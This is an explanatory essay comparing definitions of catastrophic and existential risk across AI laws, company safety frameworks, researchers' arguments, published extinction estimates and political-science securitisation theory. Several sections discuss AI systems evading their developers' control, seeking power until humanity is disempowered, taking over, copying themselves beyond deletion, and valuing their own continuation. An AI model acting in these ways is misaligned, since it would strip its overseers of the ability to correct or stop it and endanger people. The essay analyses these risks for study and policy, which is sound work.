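The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

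Serious injuries count as much as deaths, so an incident can pass the threshold without killing anyone. An incident that kills exactly 50 people and seriously injures nobody else falls short, unless the property damage is large enough. The definition excludes risks from information that people could easily have found elsewhere and from lawful activity of the federal government.

The figure of 50 mainly determines what companies have to plan for. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and regularly summarize for the state their assessments of risks from using models internally. The threshold for reporting accidents is much lower. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and this injures one person, the developer must report it as a "critical safety incident" within 15 days.

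The first version of New York's RAISE Act used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, as Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) published as S. 8828, replaces critical harm with California's definition of "catastrophic risk", almost word for word. It also states that a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as property damage. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

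### The companies' own frameworks

AI companies publish documents describing how they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. These documents contain two kinds of threshold that are easy to confuse, one for the size of a possible harm and one for what a model can do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It describes "High" and "Critical" levels of model ability for each area that could lead to such harm. A model reaches the Critical level in biology, for example, if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI thinks the spread of that ability could cause millions of deaths, far more than the thousands in its definition of severe harm.

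OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. It doesn't mean that OpenAI expects thousands of deaths. The company was still applying the Preparedness Framework then, although Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way.

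OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Its definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The document acknowledges that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. If "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework means at least 2,000, that threshold is at least 40 times the one OpenAI uses for legal compliance.

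Other companies rely more on descriptions. Google DeepMind (2025), announcing an update to its framework, wrote of harm "at severe scale", which does not by itself specify a number. On the web page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) describes thresholds based on AI ability. One concerns producing novel chemical or biological weapons, and another concerns doubling the rate of progress in AI.

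### The thresholds compared

| Definition | Deaths | Money | Time window | Single event or process | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Cirkovic: global catastrophic risk | 10,000 too few, 10 million enough | $10 billion too little, $10 trillion enough | None | Either | Makes no difference |
| U.S. Code: global catastrophic risk | No figure | No figure | None | "Events or incidents" | Makes no difference |
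| U.S. Code: existential risk | Everyone | Irrelevant | None | Any "outcome" | Impossible |
| California SB 53: catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | None | Single incident of a listed kind | Makes no difference |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027: catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property, not counting share values | None | Single incident of a listed kind | Makes no difference |
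| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework: severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | None | Either | Matters for delayed harms |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework: systemic risk | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property | None | Single incident | Makes no difference |

Leaving aside the extinction of everyone, the highest death figure is 10 million and the lowest is 50, so the ratio between them is

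10,000,000 ÷ 50 = 200,000.

This is the largest possible difference between the definitions. Bostrom and Cirkovic say only that 10 million deaths would be enough, so their boundary could be as low as just above 10,000, which would reduce the ratio to about 200. For money, the ratio is at most 10,000 ($10 trillion against $1 billion).

The two ratios differ because each definition sets a different amount of damage per death. Bostrom and Cirkovic's thresholds work out to $1 million per death at both ends of their range. California's work out to $20 million per victim, and OpenAI's "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" suggest something like $100 million. These figures aren't valuations of a human life, and there is no sign that anyone chose them deliberately, but they affect which disasters qualify. Relative to a deadly epidemic, a financial crash that kills few people qualifies more easily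 under Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition than under OpenAI's.

None of the definitions has a time window. The state laws and OpenAI's compliance document partly make up for this by requiring a single incident. Some forecasting studies instead require the deaths to occur within a fixed period of a few years.

### One in ten and the AI accident

The two test cases with the clearest numbers are "One in ten", a pandemic that kills 800 million people, and the AI accident, which kills 60 people and costs $2 billion.

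| Definition | One in ten | AI accident |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Cirkovic: global catastrophic risk | Yes | No |
| U.S. Code: global catastrophic risk | Yes | No |
| U.S. Code: existential risk | No | No |
| California and New York: catastrophic risk | Only if a frontier model contributed in a listed way | Only if a frontier model contributed in a listed way |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework: severe harm | Yes in size, but OpenAI tracks it only if frontier AI could enable it | No |
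| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework: systemic risk | Only if a frontier model contributed | Yes, if a frontier model contributed |

The pandemic killed 16 million times as many people as the state laws' threshold requires, but it qualifies only if it had a cause the laws cover, such as a frontier model giving expert-level help in making the virus. If it came from an animal market, it would not qualify, because the laws regulate a particular product.

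The AI accident passes both numerical thresholds, but California's law might not cover it. The system involved might be an automatic signalling program for trains, trained with a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations, in which case the law doesn't apply. Even with a frontier model, an accident is hard to fit into the three listed kinds of incident. It involves no weapon, and an unintended death would not normally be murder if a human had caused it. The accident would most plausibly qualify if the model had evaded someone's control. If a frontier model killed 60 people by giving a hospital bad advice, while doing exactly what its users had asked, the deaths might fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk.

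### Why the numbers differ

A legal threshold has to be something a regulator can prove. If a large developer fails to publish a framework or report an incident, for instance, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Companies are entitled to know in advance which risks their frameworks have to cover. Lawyers can use medical records to argue about whether 51 people were seriously injured, but they would find it harder to argue about whether an event was a "setback to civilisation".

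California's law also has to apply early. A low threshold makes it cover smaller disasters, which are more likely and may give warning of larger ones. If the state had used Bostrom and Cirkovic's upper figure, a company could have left a cyberattack with a million victims out of its plans.

Bostrom and Cirkovic, by contrast, wanted specialists in volcanoes, pandemics and nuclear war to compare their subjects, so that society wouldn't fixate on whichever danger was in the news. A category that included every accident with 51 victims would be useless for that. OpenAI gives a similar reason for the high threshold in its Preparedness Framework. It wants the most severe risks to receive attention in proportion to their size, and it deals with many lesser harms by other means. OpenAI uses both numbers, in documents with different purposes, so the gap between them can't just reflect a disagreement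 about how bad a disaster has to be.

### For and against a sharp threshold

A sharp threshold lets people with different values reach the same answer. People who disagree about whether Comfortable dependence is a tragedy can still agree that 60 is more than 50. A sharp threshold also makes it harder for an organisation to decide afterwards that an event wasn't a catastrophe. OpenAI's earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* gave no number. Its definition of catastrophic risk covered the severe harm or death of "many individuals" and included existential risk. A reader could not tell whether 60 people counted as "many", but 60 is clearly too few under the 2025 wording.

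The drawback of a numerical threshold is that the exact number is arbitrary. A committee analysis by the California State Assembly describes a draft of SB 53 with a threshold of more than 100 people, which the legislature later cut to more than 50. New York made almost the same cut a few months later. In both states, the amendment would have changed an incident that killed 70 people and did little property damage from an ordinary accident to a catastrophe. Laws often set arbitrary limits, such as speed limits, and this does no great harm as long as nobody mistakes the threshold for an empirical finding about disasters. Researchers who borrow a legal threshold for a survey could easily make that mistake.

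A definition can include an exact number and still be vague in its other terms. A court could struggle to decide whether a model "materially contributed" to a death, or whether two explosions on the same afternoon were a single incident.

The more serious objection is that thresholds based on single incidents miss harms that accumulate. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier version of the bill that covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The enacted version covers only a single incident. Suppose a criminal group uses a frontier model in 40 separate attacks over two years, and each attack kills 30 people. A prosecutor could have argued under the earlier wording that the attacks were one scheme that killed 1,200 people. The enacted wording counts each attack separately, so none reaches the threshold of 51 deaths.

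OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no single-incident rule, but the company closely tracks an ability only if the resulting harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". This means that people would feel the harm immediately or that no feasible measure could prevent it once the process had begun. Like a single-incident rule, the test excludes some slow harms, namely those that society could still correct. This is a sensible way to set priorities if society does correct them. Neither part of the test requires permanent damage to humanity's future, so a pandemic from which humanity fully recovers can pass.

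This choice has caused the most argument over persuasion. OpenAI's first framework tracked AI's power to persuade people as a risk, but the 2025 version dropped it because it didn't fit the criteria for severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the company said it would handle the risk through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and by watching for violations after release. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz granted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion itself, but found OpenAI's argument for dropping the category unconvincing. The first framework had described a critical level at which a model could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. A regime might use such a model to bring about lasting tyranny through years of elections and broadcasts that caused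 no deaths.

"Harmful manipulation" has since returned in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework as one of four categories of systemic risk. The company calls its approach to this category exploratory and has set no risk tiers for it. It expects monitoring models after release will often work better than testing them beforehand.

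## What AI researchers mean by existential risk

AI researchers rarely use the companies' thresholds when they talk about existential risk, and they have not agreed on a definition of their own. Some mean that AI kills everyone. Others include futures in which people survive but permanently lose power to AI systems. Many talk about losing control of AI as if it were the outcome, although it is a possible cause of either one. Many also give a probability of "doom" without defining it.

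### Human extinction

The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses "x-risk", the usual abbreviation, to mean the risk of extinction from AI, and "the probability of x-risk" to mean the probability of that extinction. Fixing the outcome makes the stakes easy to calculate. If mathematicians could lower the probability by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is 0.001 times the world's population, so the figure is correct only if the catastrophe kills everyone. Lowering the probability of Comfortable dependence by the same amount would save no lives.

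Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, also chose to focus on extinction, for its "relative concreteness, and agreeability". They wanted computer scientists to discuss the subject, and thought the discussion would be more focused if everyone had the same outcome in mind and agreed that it was important. They considered lesser global catastrophes morally important too, but thought predicting which ones AI might cause would involve a great deal of speculation.

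A concrete outcome also lets researchers use the historical record. Critch and Krueger note that nature has not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough way of estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* periods without it. For 100 centuries, that is 1/102, or about a 1% chance of natural extinction in the coming century. They conclude that if humans go extinct this century, human activity will almost certainly be the cause.

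Critch and Krueger distinguish extinction from its possible causes. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and humanity could not stop it. Prepotent AI causes extinction only if humans cannot survive the conditions it creates. They treat human enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on machines and lose their own abilities, as a hazardous social condition that could make extinction more likely. Under this usage, comfortable dependence would not count as a catastrophe, though it would be a reason to worry about a later one.

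### Extinction or permanent disempowerment

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used a broader meaning in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith divided the argument for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. People become able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how to gain power (65%).
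2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do so but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion (65%).
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
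6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six gives about 5%, a figure that Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%.

The first five premises are about what will happen, and the sixth is a judgement of how bad that would be. The sixth could be true even if nobody died. Carlsmith thought it nearly certain because people who have permanently lost power can no longer steer civilisation towards the futures they value.

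If AI systems brought about either of two test cases, Comfortable dependence or Replacement, against human intentions, premise 5 would be true, but a person who cares mainly about how well conscious beings live might reject premise 6. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's first five probabilities but gave the sixth only 50% would get a total of 2.7%. That person would expect the same events as Carlsmith but report about half the existential risk.

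A defender of the premise can reply that the test cases assume a good outcome, which nobody could count on when machines took control. People would have no remedy if the machines later treated them badly. This is a good reason to count most disempowerment as catastrophic in expectation, but it doesn't show that a future in which people stayed comfortable would be a catastrophe.

Carlsmith's argument also leaves out some outcomes that Bostrom and Ord would include. One is lasting tyranny, in which a regime might use perfectly obedient AI to rule for ever. Nearly everyone would be powerless, but Carlsmith's argument is about AI that seeks power for itself, and this AI would be doing what its owners intended.

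### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Carlsmith's premises suggest a takeover, though it need not be sudden. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence kills everyone or cripples civilisation beyond recovery, from "accumulative" risks, in which smaller harms build up and make each other worse until society can no longer absorb a shock. Kasirzadeh imagines AI-driven manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic instability and violations of rights together weakening institutions until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

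The distinction is about how a catastrophe comes about, since both routes can lead to the same outcome. Like other harms that build up slowly, an accumulative catastrophe could stay below a threshold based on single incidents. The hypothesis depends on society failing to repair the smaller harms as they arise, and a scenario can illustrate such a failure but can't establish how likely it is.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a gradual route to existential catastrophe that needs no triggering event. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI can do all these things better or more cheaply, that dependence disappears. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies, for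 example, has less reason to care what its citizens want. Votes and consumer choices still give people some influence, but this can weaken too if companies that no longer need workers win favorable laws from governments that no longer need citizens. No AI system has to rebel for this to happen, and each decision to replace a person with a machine may make sense for whoever makes it. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be a permanent loss of human influence, which they call an existential catastrophe.

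One could object that if AI systems reliably did what people asked, people could ask them to protect human interests. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that a firm or country that insists on slower human decisions loses ground to competitors that don't. The disagreement is largely about whether people could coordinate while they still had the power to enforce an agreement, which a laboratory study of how AI models behave would not settle.

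Gradual disempowerment, collapse and extinction are different enough that Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define them as separate endpoints:

- In human extinction, every living member of *Homo sapiens* has disappeared.
- In irreversible civilisational collapse, humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, though some people may remain alive.
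- In permanent human disempowerment, humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, along with any realistic way of getting it back.

Under AI researchers' definitions of existential risk, people can be disempowered while alive and prosperous, so a future of comfortable dependence on AI qualifies even if nobody minds it. The replacement of humans by machines counts as extinction, even if the machines are happy. Handing decisions to AI isn't enough to count as disempowerment, because people may keep the right to overrule or replace the systems.

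Sienicki and Sienicki note that the endpoints may overlap. If humanity went extinct, it would also have no civilisation and no influence, so extinction satisfies all three definitions. A forecaster who gave 5% to extinction and 15% to permanent disempowerment could not add the two, because the 15% might already include the 5%. Survey designers can avoid the problem by asking about disempowerment "with humans still alive".

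Separating extinction from disempowerment also affects how much evidence each claim needs. Someone arguing that AI would cause human extinction has to explain why scattered populations in different circumstances would all fail to survive or adapt, while someone arguing that it would disempower people has to explain why they could never regain their influence.

### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, describes loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This description leaves open what happens to people as a result. A program that copied itself across the internet and that nobody could delete would be out of control. If it did nothing except use other people's computers to earn cryptocurrency, though, humanity's future would be much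 as before.

More serious cases also differ widely. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* mentions the possibility that AI might keep humans as pets, and a future like the film *WALL-E*, in which people cede control until they can no longer define or even understand their destiny. It also describes people using AI that does exactly what they ask to create viruses that kill everyone. So AI can cause either loss of control or extinction without the other.

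People often name loss of control as what they fear. In October 2026, former employees of AI companies testified before the New York City Council, and Gioino (2026) reported the testimony under the headline *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*. A reader who took "more likely than not" as a probability of extinction would be leaving out the probability that everyone dies if humanity loses control.

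Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects that if people build superintelligence without better safeguards, "we will permanently lose control of it", and that if this happens "most people could die" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). This wording allows for many survivors and treats even the deaths of most people as uncertain. The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, nevertheless placed Christiano among those warning of extinction.

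### "Doom"

The informal term p(doom) means a person's probability that AI leads to disaster. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explains that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The word is also vague about causes. Axios calls it a catch-all for several "paths to catastrophe", such as criminals using AI to make weapons, or systems that escape their overseers.

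Lists of p(doom) figures don't show these differences. Scribner reports 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome" from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI scientist, said only that doom was much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Averaging these answers would be a mistake, because a person who counts permanent disempowerment as doom and a person who counts only extinction can expect the same future and still give very different numbers.

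Some researchers indicate which outcomes they include. In a statement quoted by International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that AI developers believe the technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". The words in brackets widen the claim beyond extinction without specifying how far. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI instead separated extinction from other bad outcomes. In a post that appears in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he declined to give a probability for "literal extinction" but thought that AI could go badly for humanity in a number of ways.

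### The estimates of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 led other insiders to state their own estimates publicly. The table gives the outcome, time horizon and condition for each estimate, and includes Irving's fuller statement from early October.

| Person | Figure | Outcome | Time horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade | None |
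| Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AI Security Institute | About 50% | Everyone dies because people develop AI smarter than humans | None for the deaths | None |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction | Next three years | No regulation and no coordinated slowdown |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | No new figure | "Something going wrong" | None | Depends on the path the industry and governments take |

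Hubinger's estimate is the easiest to use because the original post, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, gives both an outcome and a deadline. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) misstates the deadline for AI wiping out humanity as "this decade", although the article below it correctly says "within the next decade". At a constant yearly rate, a 10% chance by the end of the decade would be more than 20% over the full ten years.

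Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" and adds that our actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. The ten years apply to the actions, and the deaths could come later, so this is not an estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years. According to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, which reports Irving's September statement in Russian, he had earlier settled on a range of 10% to 90%, felt unable to be more exact, and eventually took the middle. The 50% therefore reflects deep uncertainty about how AI will develop rather than a detailed calculation.

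Williams first wrote that extinction within a few years seemed very likely unless governments regulated AI or the companies agreed to slow down. When asked for a percentage, he gave 70% over three years. Aaj Tak's Hindi report, *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?*, attaches that condition to the 70%. El Balad's Arabic report, *إنذار من داخل OpenAI.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يهدد بانقراض البشر خلال 3 سنوات*, includes the condition in his original post but doesn't repeat it with the 70%. In both reports, Williams adds that regulation or a slowdown is still quite possible, which makes little sense unless the 70% assumes that neither happens.

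Amodei is often quoted as giving 25%, but Axios dates that figure to 2025, when it was his probability that things would go "really, really badly". NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reports a September 2026 interview in which he said there was some chance of things going wrong, but that it was "not all that high". He preferred to talk about choices, saying the chance would be very low on the right path and could be higher than 10% on the wrong one. The outcome he describes is also vague. A severe recession would count as things going wrong, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists economic disruption among the risks, along with bioterrorism and losing control of AI.

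In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice with a "fixed, random probability of disaster". He is right that the probability depends on what people do. But a person can be uncertain about what people will do, and can include that uncertainty in a single figure. Suppose the world has an 80% chance of taking the right path, where the risk is 2%, and a 20% chance of taking the wrong one, where it is 42%. The overall risk is

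0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.42 = 0.10,

or 10%. The two conditional figures are more useful to someone deciding what to do, while the overall figure is what a reader needs in order to compare Amodei with Hubinger.

### Which estimates can be compared

The one close match to Hubinger's estimate comes from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* describes an interview in which he agreed that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not unreasonable. Both estimates cover the same outcome and period, so readers can compare them directly. They aren't independent, though, because the BBC asked Hinton about the figure just after Hubinger's post. Hinton also said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

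Hubinger and Irving both mean the death of everyone, but Irving sets no deadline. The probability of extinction at any time must be at least as high as the probability within ten years, so one person could hold both views. "Over 10%" is also only a lower limit, so Hubinger's statement would be true even if his own figure were 40%.

Comparing Williams with Hubinger requires the probability, *q*, that neither regulation nor a slowdown happens. Williams's overall probability of extinction within three years is at least 0.70 × *q*, since some risk might remain even with regulation. If *q* is 50%, his overall probability is at least 35%, and if *q* is 15%, it is at least about 10%. Williams said that action was quite possible but gave no number, so his 70% can't be converted into an unconditional estimate or used to conclude that he is seven times as worried as Hubinger.

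Amodei's statements can't be compared with any of these, because "really, really badly" and "something going wrong" could include disasters that most people would survive.

Reporters sometimes combine separate estimates. At a lecture in November 2026, Christiano said that developing AI as fast as possible would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". He also gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year people could not go about life normally because they were dead, enslaved, or affected by collateral damage. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes both statements, but opens by saying that a coin toss may be the best odds of averting a world-ending takeover "over the next year or so". This opening applies the second estimate's timeframe to the odds from the first and omits the condition that developers go as fast as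 possible.

### The objection from present harms

Some AI researchers think the whole category of existential risk draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues made this case in March 2023, in response to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that talk of hypothetical future risks ignores the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without consent, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. These harms have identifiable victims, and regulators could act on them without predicting what a superintelligence would do. The computer scientist Wendy Hall raised a related doubt about motives, saying that some of the September warnings could be "PR and marketing" before the companies sold shares to the public, according to International Business Times.

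Critch and Krueger reply that the two kinds of problem are connected. Unfair or unaccountable AI may not threaten anyone's survival today, but if AI becomes powerful enough to affect the whole world, failures to govern it well could become matters of existential safety. They acknowledge leaving out many present-day safety and social issues, but say they did so to keep their work focused and not as a judgement of those issues' importance. Critics could fairly respond that if enough researchers narrow their focus in the same way, those issues will be neglected whatever each researcher intended.

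For *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is some evidence that the warnings don't crowd out other public concerns. It is little evidence about research funding or legislators' time, which are limited in a way that worry may not be.

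Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis would make the choice between addressing present harms and addressing existential risk less stark, because manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption are both present harms and possible steps towards a collapse. Someone who accepted the hypothesis could work on these problems for either reason. It may not satisfy critics who think that an unjust arrest caused by faulty face recognition deserves attention even if it has no effect on humanity's long-term future.

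## What political scientists mean by an existential threat

Political scientists were writing about existential threats before AI became a public worry, and most of them meant threats to something smaller than humanity. They use the term for a danger to the survival of something valued, which they call the referent object. An invading army can be an existential threat to a state, a popular uprising to a regime, and forced assimilation to a people.

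A state can cease to exist without its people dying, as East Germany did when it joined West Germany in 1990. The loss can also be temporary. Russia, Prussia and Austria finished dividing Poland in 1795, and a Polish state reappeared in 1918. A political scientist could say that Poland had faced an existential threat and succumbed to it. By the philosophers' definitions, the partition was not an existential catastrophe, because it did not destroy humanity's future.

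The focus on states comes in large part from international relations, the branch of political science that studies how states deal with each other. Farrell (2026), in *International relations has a problem with the future*, outlines its three main schools. Realists think states pursue power and survival because they have to, liberals are more hopeful about cooperation, and constructivists study norms and identities. Realists think a state's survival comes before its other aims because no higher authority will rescue it.

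Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde widened the list of referent objects in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Alongside military and political security, they wrote about economic, environmental and "societal" security. Dandrifosse's *The Societal Sector* summarises the referent object of societal security as a community with a shared identity. A people could fail to survive in this sense if it lost its language and customs, even if all its members were alive and their state was intact.

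### How an issue becomes an existential threat

The same book gives the fullest statement of securitisation theory, which is about how people come to treat something as a matter of survival. An early version is in Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, a chapter that opens by recalling that in the mid-1980s people used the concept of security a great deal and thought about it very little. The theory has four steps:

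1. An actor, such as a government minister, declares that something threatens the survival of a referent object.
2. The actor demands measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as emergency powers, secrecy or force.
3. An audience, such as a parliament or the public, accepts the claim.
4. The emergency measures follow.

A declaration that has not yet won over its audience is only a "securitising move". Moving an issue back into ordinary politics is "desecuritisation".

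The AI warnings of autumn 2026 fit the first two steps well. Evan Hubinger and other insiders declared that AI might kill everyone, with humanity as the referent object. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The audience was split. Most Americans told pollsters they were concerned about human survival, but President Trump dismissed fears of rogue AI as a hoax, according to Financial Express' *Apocalypse vs acceleration*. The fourth step had not followed, since Ansari was still asking for a pause.

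Governments can take exceptional measures even when no one has settled whether humanity is in danger. Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after release, then lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. The worry was that the model could carry out cyberattacks, so the referent object was presumably the country's computer networks and what depends on them.

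Securitisation scholars don't have to decide whether a threat is real. An article for E-International Relations explains that an issue becomes a security issue because an actor has defined something as an existential threat, not because the threat objectively exists. A securitisation scholar reading Hubinger's "over 10%" would look at who made the claim, who believed it and what they then agreed to.

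The theory gives some surprising results for the seven test cases. The AI accident, which kills 60 people, could become an existential threat if officials persuaded the public that it endangered the nation. Comfortable dependence might never become one, because its people are content and nobody has a reason to declare an emergency. These results are not a fault in the theory, which is about how people treat dangers, but they do mean that a list of successfully securitised issues is a poor guide to which dangers are greatest. An AI researcher who wants to know whether everyone will die needs to know whether the claimed threat is real.

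Later scholars have argued about the steps. Some doubt that the measures must be exceptional. They study how routine paperwork and surveillance can turn something into a security matter without a dramatic announcement.

Securitisation is not a recommendation either. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, recall that Wæver was criticizing scholars who wanted "security" to include the environment, poverty and gender equality. He worried that the word would bring its us-and-them thinking into those subjects. On this view, calling climate change an existential threat might win it attention and money, but could also put generals in charge of it.

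### Nuclear weapons and two kinds of survival

Nuclear weapons made it harder to think about the survival of one state at a time. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, cites John Herz, who wrote in 1957 that a hard shell around its territory had defined the modern state, and that air power and nuclear weapons had dissolved that shell. Each country's cities became vulnerable to retaliation. Gunitsky thinks this vulnerability makes deterrence work, since a government that expects devastating retaliation has a strong reason not to attack.

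A strategist who cares about one state could see this as a success, because a country with nuclear weapons is hard to conquer. Someone who cares about humanity also has to ask what happens if deterrence fails. Hobson and Corry mention the "nuclear realists" after the Second World War, including Herz, Bertrand Russell, Günther Anders and Lewis Mumford, who were concerned with the survival of civilisation as well as the rivalry of states. Some political thinkers were therefore treating humanity as the referent object decades before Bostrom defined existential risk.

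The danger they wrote about remains. Nine countries hold about 12,187 nuclear warheads, according to Salon's *Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever. We can change that* (2026). In January 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how near the world is to catastrophe, at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. Nobody can convert that setting into a probability, because the clock has no time horizon and no scale linking seconds to probabilities.

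Gunitsky doubts that deterrence theory will help much with AI. A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, has no territory, population or industry to lose. People could threaten to switch it off, but that would deter it only if it expected them to do so and valued its own continuation. Copies of it might also be running elsewhere.

Gunitsky finds a better match in the study of civil-military relations. A government needs an army strong enough to defend it, but an army that strong could also overthrow it. Rulers who fear a coup often promote loyal officers over competent ones and split up the chain of command, which makes the army safer for them but worse at fighting. Gunitsky compares this to AI safety measures that work by limiting what a system can do. A coup takes power from a government but leaves most of the population alive, so the threat in this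 comparison resembles disempowerment more than extinction.

### Sears and existential security

The political scientist Nathan Sears put humanity at the centre of a framework for security policy. His *Existential Security* (2020) defines "anthropogenic existential threats" as threats that originate in human agency and could cause at least the collapse of civilisation and at most human extinction. His later dissertation covered nuclear war, climate catastrophe and AI.

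Sears's definition partly overlaps with Bostrom's. An asteroid that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe for Bostrom, but it falls outside Sears's category because no human caused it. A nuclear war that killed 99.9% of people and brought down civilisation would meet Sears's minimum even if the survivors' descendants eventually rebuilt everything. It would not qualify under Bostrom's definition, which requires a permanent loss.

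Lasting tyranny and Comfortable dependence don't meet Sears's minimum, because civilisation continues and people survive. Replacement meets it if human actions led to it, because it ends in human extinction, even if the machines thrive. The pandemic in One in ten would have to be man-made and bring down civilisation to count. Because Sears uses the word "could", threats are classed by what they are able to cause, so a danger with a one in a million chance of ending civilisation is still an existential threat.

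Sears treats security as the protection of a referent object from threats to its survival. In national security policy that object is the state, and in "human security", a rival approach, it is individual people. Sears thinks both have serious limitations for threats to everyone and proposes a third approach, "existential security", with humankind as the referent object. The national approach could make matters worse because each state's survival depends on what the others do, which Sears calls survival interdependence.

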